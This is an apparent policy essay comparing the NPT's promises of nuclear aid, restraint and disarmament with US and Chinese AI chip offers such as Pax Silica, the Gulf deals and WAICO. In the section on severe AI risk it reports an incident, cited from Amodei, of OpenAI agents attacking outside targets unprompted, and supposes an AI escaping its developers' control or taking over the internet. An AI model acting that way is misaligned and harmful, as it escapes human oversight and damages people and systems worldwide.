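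To buy from the bank, a country must have lost its supply for reasons other than ordinary commercial trouble and be unable to find fuel elsewhere. It needs a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a clean record with the inspectors, and it must pay the market price in advance. It may not enrich the uranium further or pass it on without the IAEA's consent. It also has to find a company to make the uranium into fuel rods that fit its reactor, which may be hard if the original supplier was the only one that made them.

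No country is known to have used the fuel bank, though its supporters can reasonably reply that an emergency reserve shouldn't be judged by how often it is used. A more serious weakness is that the countries most likely to lose their fuel supply for political reasons are those under suspicion, and an IAEA finding against them would disqualify them from buying. The bank suits a country with one or two reactors and good relations with the inspectors, but it would not have reassured Iran. In 2026 the Non-Aligned Movement still urged caution about fuel assurances and asked that any scheme respect the principle of non-discrimination.

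### Article V and the explosions nobody supplied

Article V made the treaty's most specific promise of technology, but it delivered nothing. In the 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours and to free natural gas from rock. Non-nuclear-weapon states wanted a share of the expected benefits because the treaty barred them from having nuclear explosive devices of any kind.

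Under the text published by UNODA, these benefits will be available to them without discrimination. The charge for the devices must be as low as possible and exclude research and development costs. An international body with adequate representation of non-nuclear-weapon states was to handle requests, and negotiations on it were to start as soon as possible after the treaty took effect.

The international body that Article V called for was never created, and no nuclear-weapon state ever supplied a peaceful nuclear explosion to another party. The United States carried out 27 tests for its programme and stopped in 1973 because of radioactive contamination, public opposition and poor economics. The Soviet Union set off more than 120 civilian explosions on its own territory before it stopped in 1988. India called its 1974 test a peaceful nuclear explosion, which damaged the idea's reputation.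 The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, still not in force, would prohibit all nuclear explosions, and NPT parties agreed in 2000 to interpret Article V in light of it.

The non-nuclear states lost little when Article V was never carried out, since the nuclear powers gave up peaceful nuclear explosions too. Article IV is much vaguer than Article V, which had a pricing rule and a planned institution. But the IAEA was already running an aid programme when the treaty came into force, so states had a way to act on Article IV.

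### Complaints at the 2026 Review Conference

By 2026 developing countries' main grievances about peaceful uses were money and restrictions. According to the United Nations, Cameroon said that technical cooperation was often underfunded or subject to conditions. It asked for predictable funding with no conditions unrelated to safeguards, and for donors to stop using voluntary contributions to exert influence. The Non-Aligned Movement called for a higher fund target so that the IAEA could carry out unfunded projects. Britain acknowledged that the number of these "footnote-a" projects was growing, but proposed partnerships with industry and "non traditional" backers instead.

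Cameroon proposed that any measure limiting the right to peaceful uses of nuclear technology be justified under the treaty and reviewed periodically by the parties. China supported developing countries that wanted an end to "excessively restrictive and discriminatory" export controls. Canada, Norway and Japan replied that export controls build trust, which makes nuclear trade easier. Nuclear suppliers have added conditions that non-nuclear states never agreed to, though Goodman finds little empirical evidence that these have infringed anyone's rights.

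The Non-Aligned Movement also complained that countries outside the NPT had obtained nuclear materials and technology, particularly from some nuclear-weapon states. If a country can stay outside the treaty, keep its weapons and still buy reactors, Article IV gives it less reason to join.

Iran had the gravest complaint. The United States and Israel had attacked its nuclear facilities while they were under IAEA safeguards, and Iran argued that this undermined the foundation of the treaty. Article IV does not mention attacks, but a country that opens its facilities to inspectors expects some security for them. Many countries, though not all, think the laws of war forbid such attacks.

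The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it, and objected that the final draft had dropped an earlier condemnation of the attacks. Cameroon's funding requests were not adopted because the whole text failed, although they were not what divided the conference.

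### Whether assistance helps states build weapons

Apart from cost, suppliers have reason to be cautious because peaceful nuclear aid can help a country build weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful use. Scholars have tried to establish whether India's case was an exception.

*Spreading Temptation* (2009), by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, examines more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Fuhrmann compared countries year by year, accounting for differences such as industrial capacity and military threats. Countries with more agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme, particularly if they also faced frequent military disputes. Nearly 80 percent of the countries that started weapons programmes had first received civilian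 help. The exceptions were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, which started before such help was available.

Fuhrmann argues that civilian aid trains scientists and supplies equipment, which lowers the expected cost of building a bomb. Leaders who later face a threat are then more tempted to build one. He does not claim that most recipients wanted weapons from the start.

The 80 percent figure is less striking than it looks, because civilian agreements became so common after the 1950s that almost any country able to attempt a bomb would already have signed one. The statistical comparison is better evidence, but it was also disputed. In 2010 the journal *International Security*, which had published the article, printed objections from Christoph Bluth, Matthew Kroenig and two other scholars, with a reply by Fuhrmann. The critics doubted that the correlation showed causation.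 A government already thinking about weapons has good reason to seek civilian technology, and most countries that received it never tried to build a bomb. Kroenig's own research pointed to a narrower danger from help with enrichment, reprocessing or weapon design, which he called sensitive assistance.

*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, examined the IAEA's own assistance programme. It separated nuclear fuel-cycle projects from those in fields such as medicine and farming, and found that states receiving more fuel-cycle assistance were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The direction of causation is again unclear, because a state that wants a bomb would naturally ask for fuel-cycle projects. The US Government Accountability Office had raised a related concern in 2009, when it found that Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, all on Washington's list of state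 sponsors of terrorism, had received more than $55 million in IAEA assistance between 1997 and 2007.

Nicholas Miller, however, argued in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that civilian nuclear power gives a country technical capacity but also makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect. Civilian nuclear power also gives the country more to lose from sanctions, since its reactors depend on foreign fuel and parts.

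These studies support caution about fuel-cycle technology but give little reason to withhold radiotherapy machines or sterile flies. They also suggest that suppliers could not safely keep the promise of Article IV in full, because the help that did most to build an independent nuclear industry was also the most likely to help a state build a bomb sooner.

### What the offer was worth

For a typical poor state, Article IV brought a small but real benefit. A million dollars a year can train medical physicists, equip a laboratory or pay part of the cost of a cancer centre. It cannot transform an economy, and some of the aid would have come without the NPT. But such a state also gave up very little by joining. Tanzania, for example, had no prospect of building a nuclear weapon in 1970, so even modest help could leave it better off.

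States with a serious nuclear industry had more at stake, and IAEA aid was almost irrelevant to them. West Germany and Japan worried that the treaty would handicap their companies and that inspectors might take commercial secrets. The drafters took some account of these concerns in the preamble, which endorses inspection by instruments at "certain strategic points", an approach West Germany had promoted to limit inspectors' access to its plants.

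Both countries later built large nuclear industries under inspection, including enrichment plants in each and a costly reprocessing programme in Japan. They still needed foreign suppliers' consent for some activities, and Iran's experience shows that the right to civilian nuclear technology does little to protect a country whose declarations other governments don't believe. But for a state in good standing, that right was worth far more than the aid because the state could own the technology outright. A Malaysian company, by contrast, needs a US licence to buy advanced chips even for civilian work.

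## What the United States and China offer countries that want AI computing power

The United States and China both make offers to countries that want computing power, so chip controls do come with something in return. The United States has agreed in principle to let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) import several times as many advanced chips in one year as the AI Diffusion Rule's basic country quota allowed in three. China has set up an international organisation for AI and promised to train thousands of people from developing countries. But neither government has given any country a right to computing power, and the largest American offers have gone to very wealthy countries.

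### An export programme for American technology

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order on 23 July 2025, about ten weeks after his administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. Under the order, groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages for sale abroad. Each package must include chips and servers, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for a particular use, such as health care or farming. The companies name the countries they want to sell to and the federal help they want.

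The Secretary of Commerce chooses among the proposals after consulting other departments and the White House science office. The winning companies get priority access to government loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and feasibility studies. They must still comply with US export controls, so a package for Indonesia could win federal backing and then wait for an export licence.

The programme promotes exports, and the order gives foreign governments no way to apply. A country short of money could still benefit if American lenders financed a data centre there, much as Russian credit is paying for Bangladesh's reactors, but it would have to repay the loan.

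The opinion piece *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), in Pakistan's *Express Tribune*, calls the American offer membership in a "gated alliance" whose technology Washington can take back. This description is harsh, since no country has to use the American programme, but its critics and defenders roughly agree about its purpose. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said at the Hudson Institute that winning the AI race means making American-led systems "the global default".

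### Chips for the Gulf

The largest offers of hardware came out of President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025. Bauerle Danzman (2026), in *A Strategy of Extraction*, puts the offer to the UAE at 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year and describes a comparable arrangement for Saudi Arabia, tied to a $600 billion investment package. At roughly $30,000 each, the UAE's chips would cost $15 billion a year. The IAEA's entire technical assistance spending for 2024 would buy around 5,000 chips at that price.

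The 500,000 figure is best read as a ceiling, because exporters still need licences for the shipments. It also overstates what Emirati companies would own, because under the terms reported in May 2025, about a fifth of the chips would go to G42, the country's main AI company, and most of the rest to American firms building data centres in the Emirates. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. For G42, that was about a third of its reported yearly share.

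In return, the UAE promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as those it builds at home, and to align its national security rules more closely with those of the United States. The Commerce Department attached security and reporting requirements to the November licences. The Gulf deals are therefore fairly demanding bargains, but each government negotiated its own.

Bauerle Danzman, a political scientist, thinks this way of allocating chips is arbitrary and open to abuse. The Biden administration wanted the Emirati firm to get rid of its Huawei hardware and accept strict security conditions. Around the time Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff brokered looser terms, an investment firm with the same chairman as the Emirati firm bought $2 billion of a digital currency from a company that Witkoff and Trump co-founded with their sons. The White House has denied any conflict of interest.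 Either way, other governments have trouble using the deal as a precedent because they cannot tell which part of it secured the chips.

South Korea was in the top tier under the AI Diffusion Rule, but according to Bauerle Danzman, it now faces conditions that include investing in data centres in the United States, and Commerce Department officials have cited the Gulf deals as their template. Even China can buy some chips, since the administration approved H200 sales in December 2025 in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue.

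### What the Pax Silica signatories promise

Pax Silica is the closest thing the United States has to a multilateral offer. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to bring together countries that matter to AI supply chains, from mines to data centres. The original signatories were the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about a page and a half long and contains one sentence on access. In it, the signatories say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of technology behind the AI economy. They name compute and semiconductors among the areas for partnership but set no quantities or dates. They also do not define "trusted partner", so a signatory cannot be certain that it counts as one.

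The signatories also stress the importance of cooperating to enforce their own policies on sensitive technology. A government that joins therefore endorses export controls in general terms and receives a promise of effort on supply. Article IV is also vague, but its parties "undertake to facilitate" exchanges, and that commitment is legally binding.

Pax Silica's membership grew quickly. Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* lists Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama and the European Union among those that joined at a second summit in June 2026. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, and says 35 economies signed a separate statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership". Bean reports that critics call Pax Silica non-binding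 and centred on the United States, but defends it as the best-placed grouping of its kind.

On 15 November 2026 ten members, the seven original signatories plus India, Qatar and the UAE, went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Most of the text concerns protection, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The ten agreed on a common way to identify technologies and infrastructure that need safeguarding, and called for stronger enforcement of national policies. They also proposed five working groups, including groups on supply chain cooperation and AI adoption.

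The signatories acknowledged that mutually beneficial access to new technology is important, but the published accounts mention no guaranteed supply of chips. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes the declaration as political cooperation without the legal obligations of a treaty.

As part of Pax Silica, the State Department said in March 2026 that it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a fund for critical minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of this Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. A second project, worth up to $50 million, would check cargo with AI and speed up customs for approved shippers, starting in Panama. That could make trade easier for honest buyers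 and smuggling harder, but neither project is meant to buy compute for countries that lack it.

### Singapore signs, and then needs a licence

Singapore has been in Pax Silica from the start. *U.S., S. Korea, other partners sign 'Pax Silica' declaration* (Azernews, 2025), citing the South Korean news agency Yonhap, lists it among the seven countries that signed on 12 December 2025. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) confirms that Singapore signed again in San Francisco. The day after that second signing, a Monday, BIS put the November 2026 rule on public display, and by Thursday exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to Singaporean companies.

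It is hard to argue that the United States broke a promise. The promise was only to "endeavor" to provide access, and a licence requirement isn't a refusal. American officials can also describe the requirement as one of the national policies that signatories agreed to help enforce, and they had specific worries about chips passing through Singapore, including those behind the investigation of Megaspeed. Singapore therefore can't base a complaint on any clause in either declaration.

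Membership of Pax Silica does not exempt a country from chip licence requirements. Qatar and the UAE signed alongside Singapore, yet exporters need a licence to ship chips to them. India, also a member, was not in the first group of signatories, as NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* notes, but exporters need no country-specific licence to ship chips there. BIS evidently bases its decisions on diversion risk.

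Singapore may still gain something from belonging to Pax Silica. Its officials will sit in working groups with the Americans whose colleagues write the rules, and a small state with good diplomats can do a lot with that access. If BIS eventually lifts the requirement, Singapore's membership may be part of the reason.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

China's main offer is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Besides China, the founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya and Ethiopia. Eight more countries signed at the end of the month, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania.

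The list overlaps with the American one. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia were founders of WAICO four months before BIS put all three under a licence requirement. Kazakhstan, also a founder, had joined Pax Silica only weeks earlier. For these governments at least, joining a Chinese organisation seems to be a way to keep their options open rather than choose a side.

WAICO resembles the IAEA more than Pax Silica does, because it is an intergovernmental organisation based on a treaty. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) says that any state may join. Magliveras (2026) explains that its Council decides by consensus where possible and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting. The quorum is two-thirds of all members. If only the minimum 25 of the 37 members attended and all of them voted, 17 could pass a decision even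 if China objected.

It is less clear how much there will be to decide. SESEC lists three priorities: building members' capacity to use AI, matching suppliers with customers, and supporting the United Nations. The work on capacity consists of policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) adds harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source software. None of this is a commitment to supply chips. The matching service might lead a member to buy Chinese servers, but that would be an ordinary sale.

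China's president made the country's specific pledges in a separate speech the day after the signing. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) promised developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years, an average of about eight places a year for each of roughly 130 countries. He also promised AI application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. Like the IAEA's work on cancer and cattle disease, a warning system could save many lives. Again, the speech contained no pledge of chips.

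China has an obvious reason for this, since its own companies are short of compute. It has been freer with software. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so anyone can download and run them without asking Beijing or paying a licence fee.

Open models still need hardware. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* appeared alongside news of Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. Stored at four bits per parameter, its weights alone would fill the memory of about ten H200s. A university could manage that, but a country could not serve millions of users on so few chips.

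In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer describes WAICO as a way to push developing countries towards Chinese AI technology. Schaefer thinks the offer is more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts at such organisations, because many countries cannot afford the best American models and dislike institutions they did not help build. But Schaefer wants to see a broader range of countries sign before concluding that WAICO is gaining support. Another contributor, Rebecca Arcesati, notes reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access to some open models.

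### Five points of comparison with Article IV

The offers differ from one another almost as much as from the NPT. The table compares them with Article IV and the IAEA assistance through which states partly carry it out.

| | Article IV and IAEA aid | AI Exports Program | Gulf chip deals | Pax Silica | WAICO and China's pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is entitled | Every NPT party, to peaceful use; IAEA members may request aid | No foreign country; companies apply | The UAE and Saudi Arabia, subject to licences | No one; signatories promise effort towards "trusted partners" | Any state may join; training is for developing countries |
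| On what conditions | Peaceful purpose and safeguards | Compliance with US export rules | Investment, security and reporting | Cooperation in protecting technology | Signing the agreement, for membership |
| Who decides | Sellers on trade; IAEA board on aid | US Secretary of Commerce | US government | Each government for itself | WAICO Council; Chinese government on its own pledges |
| How it can end | A state leaves the treaty; sellers and donors can stop earlier | The president or Commerce changes the programme | Washington refuses or revokes licences | A government stops cooperating | China stops paying; a member leaves |
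| Who reviews delivery | NPT parties every five years; IAEA members | US agencies | The governments concerned | Signatories, through proposed working groups | WAICO Council; no outside body for China's own pledges |

Article IV of the NPT looks weaker in this comparison than its admirers might expect. It gives no country an enforceable claim to a reactor, and a seller or donor can withdraw at will. On the narrow question of hardware, a poor country could not count on delivery under the NPT either.

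The treaty did more for states that could build or buy technology for themselves, as Japan did. None of the American or Chinese offers gives Malaysia the same freedom with chips, because each is a favour or a sale that leaves the licence requirement in place.

Most nuclear power reactors need fresh fuel every year or two, so a supplier that stops selling can eventually shut one down. A chip keeps working after its supplier stops selling, though it falls behind newer ones within a few years. A customer who rents compute is much more exposed, because the provider can close the account at once. Downloaded model weights are the hardest to take back, which is an advantage of China's open models over American models that run only on their owners' servers.

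Under the NPT, the accepted ground for cutting off nuclear supplies to a state is its failure to keep nuclear work peaceful and under inspection, although suppliers have had other motives. The United States has no comparable set of grounds for withdrawing from its chip deals. Bauerle Danzman points out that in March 2026 Trump threatened to end all trade with Spain because it would not let American forces use joint bases for strikes on Iran. The threat did not concern chips, but a government that relies on American compute would be unwise to ignore it.

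Article IV has its clearest advantage in the review of whether states keep their promises. The IAEA publishes its members' payment record, and donor states had to hear Cameroon's complaints at the 2026 Review Conference. Countries promised AI support have no regular forum in which to ask what has happened to it. Bureaucracy Times had to search grant listings to learn about the Panama project, and found its estimated total funding listed as zero, against a promised maximum of $50 million, though that may be a clerical matter.

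### The case for deals over a treaty

The Trump administration does not want an Article IV for AI. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* reports that at a summit in India in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology chief, rejected multilateral governance and favoured bilateral deals. There is a serious case for this position, based mainly on quantity and speed.

More than four years passed between the General Assembly's call for a non-proliferation treaty in 1965 and the treaty's entry into force. A chip that was the best available at the start of such a negotiation would be obsolete by the end. The UAE deal took shape in one visit, and six months later G42, an Emirati company, had a licence for 35,000 chips. Treaty negotiations could hardly have secured those chips as quickly, and might never have secured them, because governments do not own most of the chips and would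 be reluctant to order Nvidia to sell to particular customers.

Deals also let the United States set different conditions for different buyers. A general right to import chips would have to give a careful operator in Abu Dhabi and a shell company in Johor the same terms, or else include an inspection system that does not yet exist. American officials worried about diversion have good reason to prefer licences they can refuse.

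The comparison slightly understates the case for treaties, though, because the NPT never replaced bilateral deals. The UAE was already an NPT party when it signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States in 2009 and then bought four reactors from South Korea. The speed of bilateral deals is therefore a reason not to wait for a treaty before selling chips, but it does not show that countries with a deal would be worse off with a treaty too.

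Bilateral deals also favour countries with something to trade. The UAE had capital, cheap energy and a useful location. Tanzania has much less to offer. It joined WAICO in July and may send some officials to China for training, but neither China's pledges nor Pax Silica would help it pay for chips.

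## Promises of restraint by neighbours and by the nuclear powers

A state that joined the NPT received promises of restraint as well as technical help. Its neighbours promised not to build nuclear weapons, and most have kept that promise. The nuclear powers promised to negotiate about giving up their own weapons, which they have largely failed to do. The chip controls contain neither promise, but a state would gain much less from its neighbours limiting their compute than from their forgoing nuclear weapons, unless AI proves dangerous across borders.

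### When a neighbour's restraint is worth having

Suppose two rival states are each deciding whether to build a bomb. Each gains 2 from having its own, after paying for it, and loses 5 if its rival has one. With compute, each instead gains 5 from having its own and loses only 1 if its rival has it. The numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters. The table shows the result for one of the two states.

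| Who holds the technology | Bomb (gain 2, loss 5) | Compute (gain 5, loss 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state | 0 | 0 |
| This state only | 2 | 5 |
| The rival only | −5 | −1 |
| Both states | −3 | 4 |

If both states build bombs, each ends up at −3, so both would do better if neither built one. Yet each has a reason to build, because a bomb adds 2 to its total whatever the rival does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement helps both states if each can check on the other, because a state that cheats gains 2 only until its rival finds out and builds a bomb too. IAEA inspections make early discovery more likely.

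Argentina and Brazil were once in roughly this position. Both ran enrichment programmes outside full international inspection, and each was suspicious of the other. In 1991 they created a joint agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear sites. They joined the NPT only later, so neighbours could secure each other's restraint without the treaty. But the treaty offered that restraint to countries that could never have negotiated such an arrangement with every neighbour.

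For compute, mutual denial leaves both states worse off, at 0 instead of 4. Let *b* be the benefit a state gets from holding a technology and *h* the harm it suffers when its rival holds it. Each state gets *b* − *h* when both hold the technology and 0 when neither does, so mutual restraint leaves both better off only if *h* is greater than *b*. This is true of the bomb, where *h* is 5 and *b* is 2, but not of compute, where *h* is 1 and *b* is 5.

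The example leaves out other neighbours. A state with six rivals, each of whose compute harms it by 1, would lose 6 in total and might then prefer a regional limit. But a neighbour's compute is often useful. Companies in Singapore, which is short of land and power, rent capacity in Johor, so Malaysian data centres may well benefit them.

Chip controls don't produce mutual denial, because the United States keeps its compute while trying to keep China from getting much. This corresponds to the third row of the table, where the denied state drops from 4 to −1 and the holder rises from 4 to 5. The NPT put some countries in a similar position. India fought a border war with China in 1962, and China tested a bomb two years later. If India had joined the treaty, it would have accepted −5 for as long as China kept its weapons, when building its own would have raised that to −3. Egypt did join, although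 Israel stayed outside, and has campaigned ever since for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons.

### How severe AI risk would change the result

Compute could still meet the condition if AI in one country can do serious damage in another. If a rival's compute has a 10 percent chance of leading to a disaster that lowers the other state's payoff by 50, the expected loss is 5, which raises *h* from 1 to 6. Each state then gets −1 when both have compute, which is worse than mutual restraint. For a disaster of that size, mutual restraint is better whenever the probability exceeds 8 percent.

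The state that owns the compute may also bear a risk of this kind. If an AI system that escapes its developers' control does as much damage at home as abroad, the owner's expected benefit falls from 5 to 0. A government that believed this would not need a treaty to stop it, because it would have no reason to want the technology even if its rival held back. But a government that put the chance of disaster at 1 percent would expect a benefit of 3 when both states have compute, and would carry on. Disagreement about how likely a disaster is may therefore be a bigger obstacle to restraint than the temptation to cheat. Misuse is different because a state that attacks others with AI can keep the benefits for itself.

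The evidence for severe cross-border risk grew stronger in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cites an incident in which a swarm of AI agents built by the American company OpenAI attacked outside targets without being told to. Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A swarm that started in California would probably harm Brazil too.

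Still, this evidence gives little reason to restrict Brazil. The agents came from one of the best-equipped developers, and Amodei fears systems more capable than those agents. A typical data centre in Thailand runs models that others have trained. If the danger comes from the most advanced development, restraint by the United States and China would reduce it most, and limits on other countries would matter mainly where they stopped chips from reaching an advanced developer.

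The November 2026 rule restricts several neighbours in Southeast Asia at once, but it gives none of them an assurance about the others. BIS can approve one country's purchases and refuse another's, and the licence applications are confidential. The IAEA, by contrast, reports each year on whether it has found signs of diversion in the countries it inspects.

### Security assurances and protection by allies

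Non-nuclear states asked for security assurances because their neighbours' restraint did not protect them from the five countries that kept their nuclear weapons. A positive assurance is a promise to help the victim of a nuclear attack, and a negative assurance is a promise not to carry out such an attack.

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 255 on 19 June 1968, twelve days before the NPT opened for signature. It recognised that a nuclear attack on a non-nuclear-weapon state, or the threat of one, would require the Council, and above all its nuclear-armed permanent members, to act immediately. It also welcomed declarations by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain that they would help any non-nuclear-weapon NPT member attacked or threatened in this way. India, Pakistan, Brazil, Algeria and France abstained. The resolution's weakness was that the most likely attackers were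 permanent members, which could veto action against themselves.

Resolution 984 followed on 11 April 1995, a month before the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. This time all five nuclear-weapon states had given negative assurances, and the Council took note of them. China's had no conditions, but the other four made an exception for a non-nuclear state that attacked them or their allies in association with a nuclear-weapon state. The resolution also mentioned medical and humanitarian help for victims, and compensation from the aggressor.

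These assurances cover only nuclear attack. Russia's war on Ukraine and the American and Israeli attacks on Iran did not break them, because both used conventional weapons. Russia had, however, separately promised to respect Ukraine's borders in 1994, when Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil. Non-nuclear states have long wanted the negative assurances in a binding treaty. Latin American states have this through a protocol to their regional ban, which all five nuclear powers ratified. The United States has not yet ratified the equivalent protocols for Africa, Central Asia and the South Pacific.

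Allies of the United States got much more than this. Its nuclear protection covers some thirty non-nuclear states, and Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons* estimates that about 100 American bombs are at bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. A bomb of its own adds little deterrence for such a country and might lose it the alliance, so the gain of 2 in the example could easily become negative. Most NPT members have no such protection. Tanzania and Indonesia had to rely on the Security Council and on the low likelihood of a nuclear attack.

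The chip controls include no such assurances. The United States does not promise countries under licence requirements that it will not use AI against them, or that it will help if another country does. Some of these countries have American defence commitments for other reasons. Thailand, for example, is a US treaty ally but was still on the November 2026 list.

### What Article VI obliges the nuclear powers to do

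Under Article VI, each party "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith" on effective measures to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on effective measures towards nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament under international control. The "early date" applies only to ending the arms race. Taken literally, the article does not require any party to dismantle a warhead.

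The wording of Article VI came from a compromise. The National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, which presents declassified American memoranda, describes a fear among non-nuclear states of "being frozen indefinitely into second class status". American negotiators therefore wanted the treaty to put some obligations on the nuclear powers too, but not firm ones. Roscini's *On Certain Legal Issues Arising from Article VI of the Treaty* notes that the nuclear powers resisted including disarmament at all, and calls the article "perhaps the most ambiguous provision" of the treaty. *The Meaning of Article VI of the Treaty* also treats the exact scope of the obligation as uncertain.

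The International Court of Justice read the article more strictly. In July 1996 it answered a question from the UN General Assembly about whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons could ever be lawful. The judges split on that question but agreed unanimously that states have an obligation to "pursue in good faith and bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament. On this reading, holding talks that never produce anything is not enough. The opinion was advisory and the General Assembly had not asked about disarmament, so the nuclear powers have felt free to disagree. The Marshall Islands' suit against Britain might have led to a binding answer, but the court dismissed it without deciding what Article VI requires.

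Non-nuclear states also used the review conferences to get more specific promises. In 1995, besides the test ban, the nuclear powers agreed to early negotiations on a treaty to stop production of uranium and plutonium for weapons, and to "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals. The conference also called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, largely to satisfy Egypt and other Arab states.

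In 2000 the nuclear powers went further and gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. They also agreed to thirteen practical steps, including preserving the treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences. The United States left that treaty two years later. In 2010 the parties adopted a plan with 64 actions and agreed to hold a conference on the Middle East zone in 2012, but the conference never took place.

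The record on these promises is poor, though there has been some progress on testing. Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, on the schedule set a year earlier. It cannot enter into force until nine more states ratify it, among them the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, none of the five nuclear-weapon states has openly carried out a nuclear explosion since 1996. There has been no progress on the treaty on weapons material.

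### Warheads from the Cold War to 2026

Article VI did not slow the arms race at first. The world had fewer than 40,000 nuclear warheads when the NPT took effect in 1970, and more than 70,000 by the mid-1980s. By the start of 2026, the total had fallen more than 80 percent from its peak, to 12,187 warheads held by nine states, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor figures that L'Orient Today (2026) reports.

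Article VI probably doesn't account for most of this reduction. The big cuts came as the Cold War ended, mainly through treaties that Washington and Moscow negotiated for their own reasons. The preambles to the START treaty of 1991 and New START in 2010 refer to the two countries' obligations under Article VI, but at most the article gave governments that already wanted to cut their arsenals another reason to do so.

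More recent figures are less encouraging. The world total fell by only 144 warheads in the year to early 2026, and at that pace eliminating them all would take about 85 years. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, counts 9,745 warheads in military stockpiles, including 4,012 deployed with operational forces. The number deployed rose considerably in 2025. The rest of the world's warheads are retired and awaiting dismantlement. SIPRI says the total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling these retired warheads, and it expects new warheads to outnumber dismantled ones soon.

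New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. It had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and provided for inspections, although Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a statement on behalf of non-governmental groups, says each country could now add hundreds of warheads to missiles and other delivery systems it has already deployed. China is expanding its arsenal, France has announced an increase, and the United States has threatened to resume explosive testing. The five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT are not negotiating disarmament, and the statement concludes that none of them can credibly claim to be meeting Article VI.

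These are advocacy groups, and the nuclear powers would answer that they cannot disarm while their rivals are building up. That answer has some merit for each country separately, but Article VI calls for negotiations, which a government can offer even to rivals it distrusts, as Washington and Moscow did for most of the Cold War.

### How the 2026 Review Conference failed

Diplomats from 130 states spent four weeks in New York in April and May 2026 reviewing the treaty. A dispute over Iran began on the first day, when the Non-Aligned Movement nominated Iran as one of 35 largely ceremonial vice-presidents and the United States objected at length. By the end, the dispute was over whether the final document should say that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons.

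Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese ambassador who presided, never put the eight-page draft to the conference, which spared Washington and Tehran from having to reject it formally. According to Flatoff and Kimball, Viet said no state had blocked consensus because there was no consensus to block. He had warned beforehand that the treaty might lose its credibility if another conference failed, and afterwards he called the result "disastrous for this regime".

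Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the failure on a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone, and Russia blocked it in 2022 over references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. Goodman concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional disputes. But Viet mentioned difficulties with more than one part of the draft, so a text that didn't mention Iran might also have failed.

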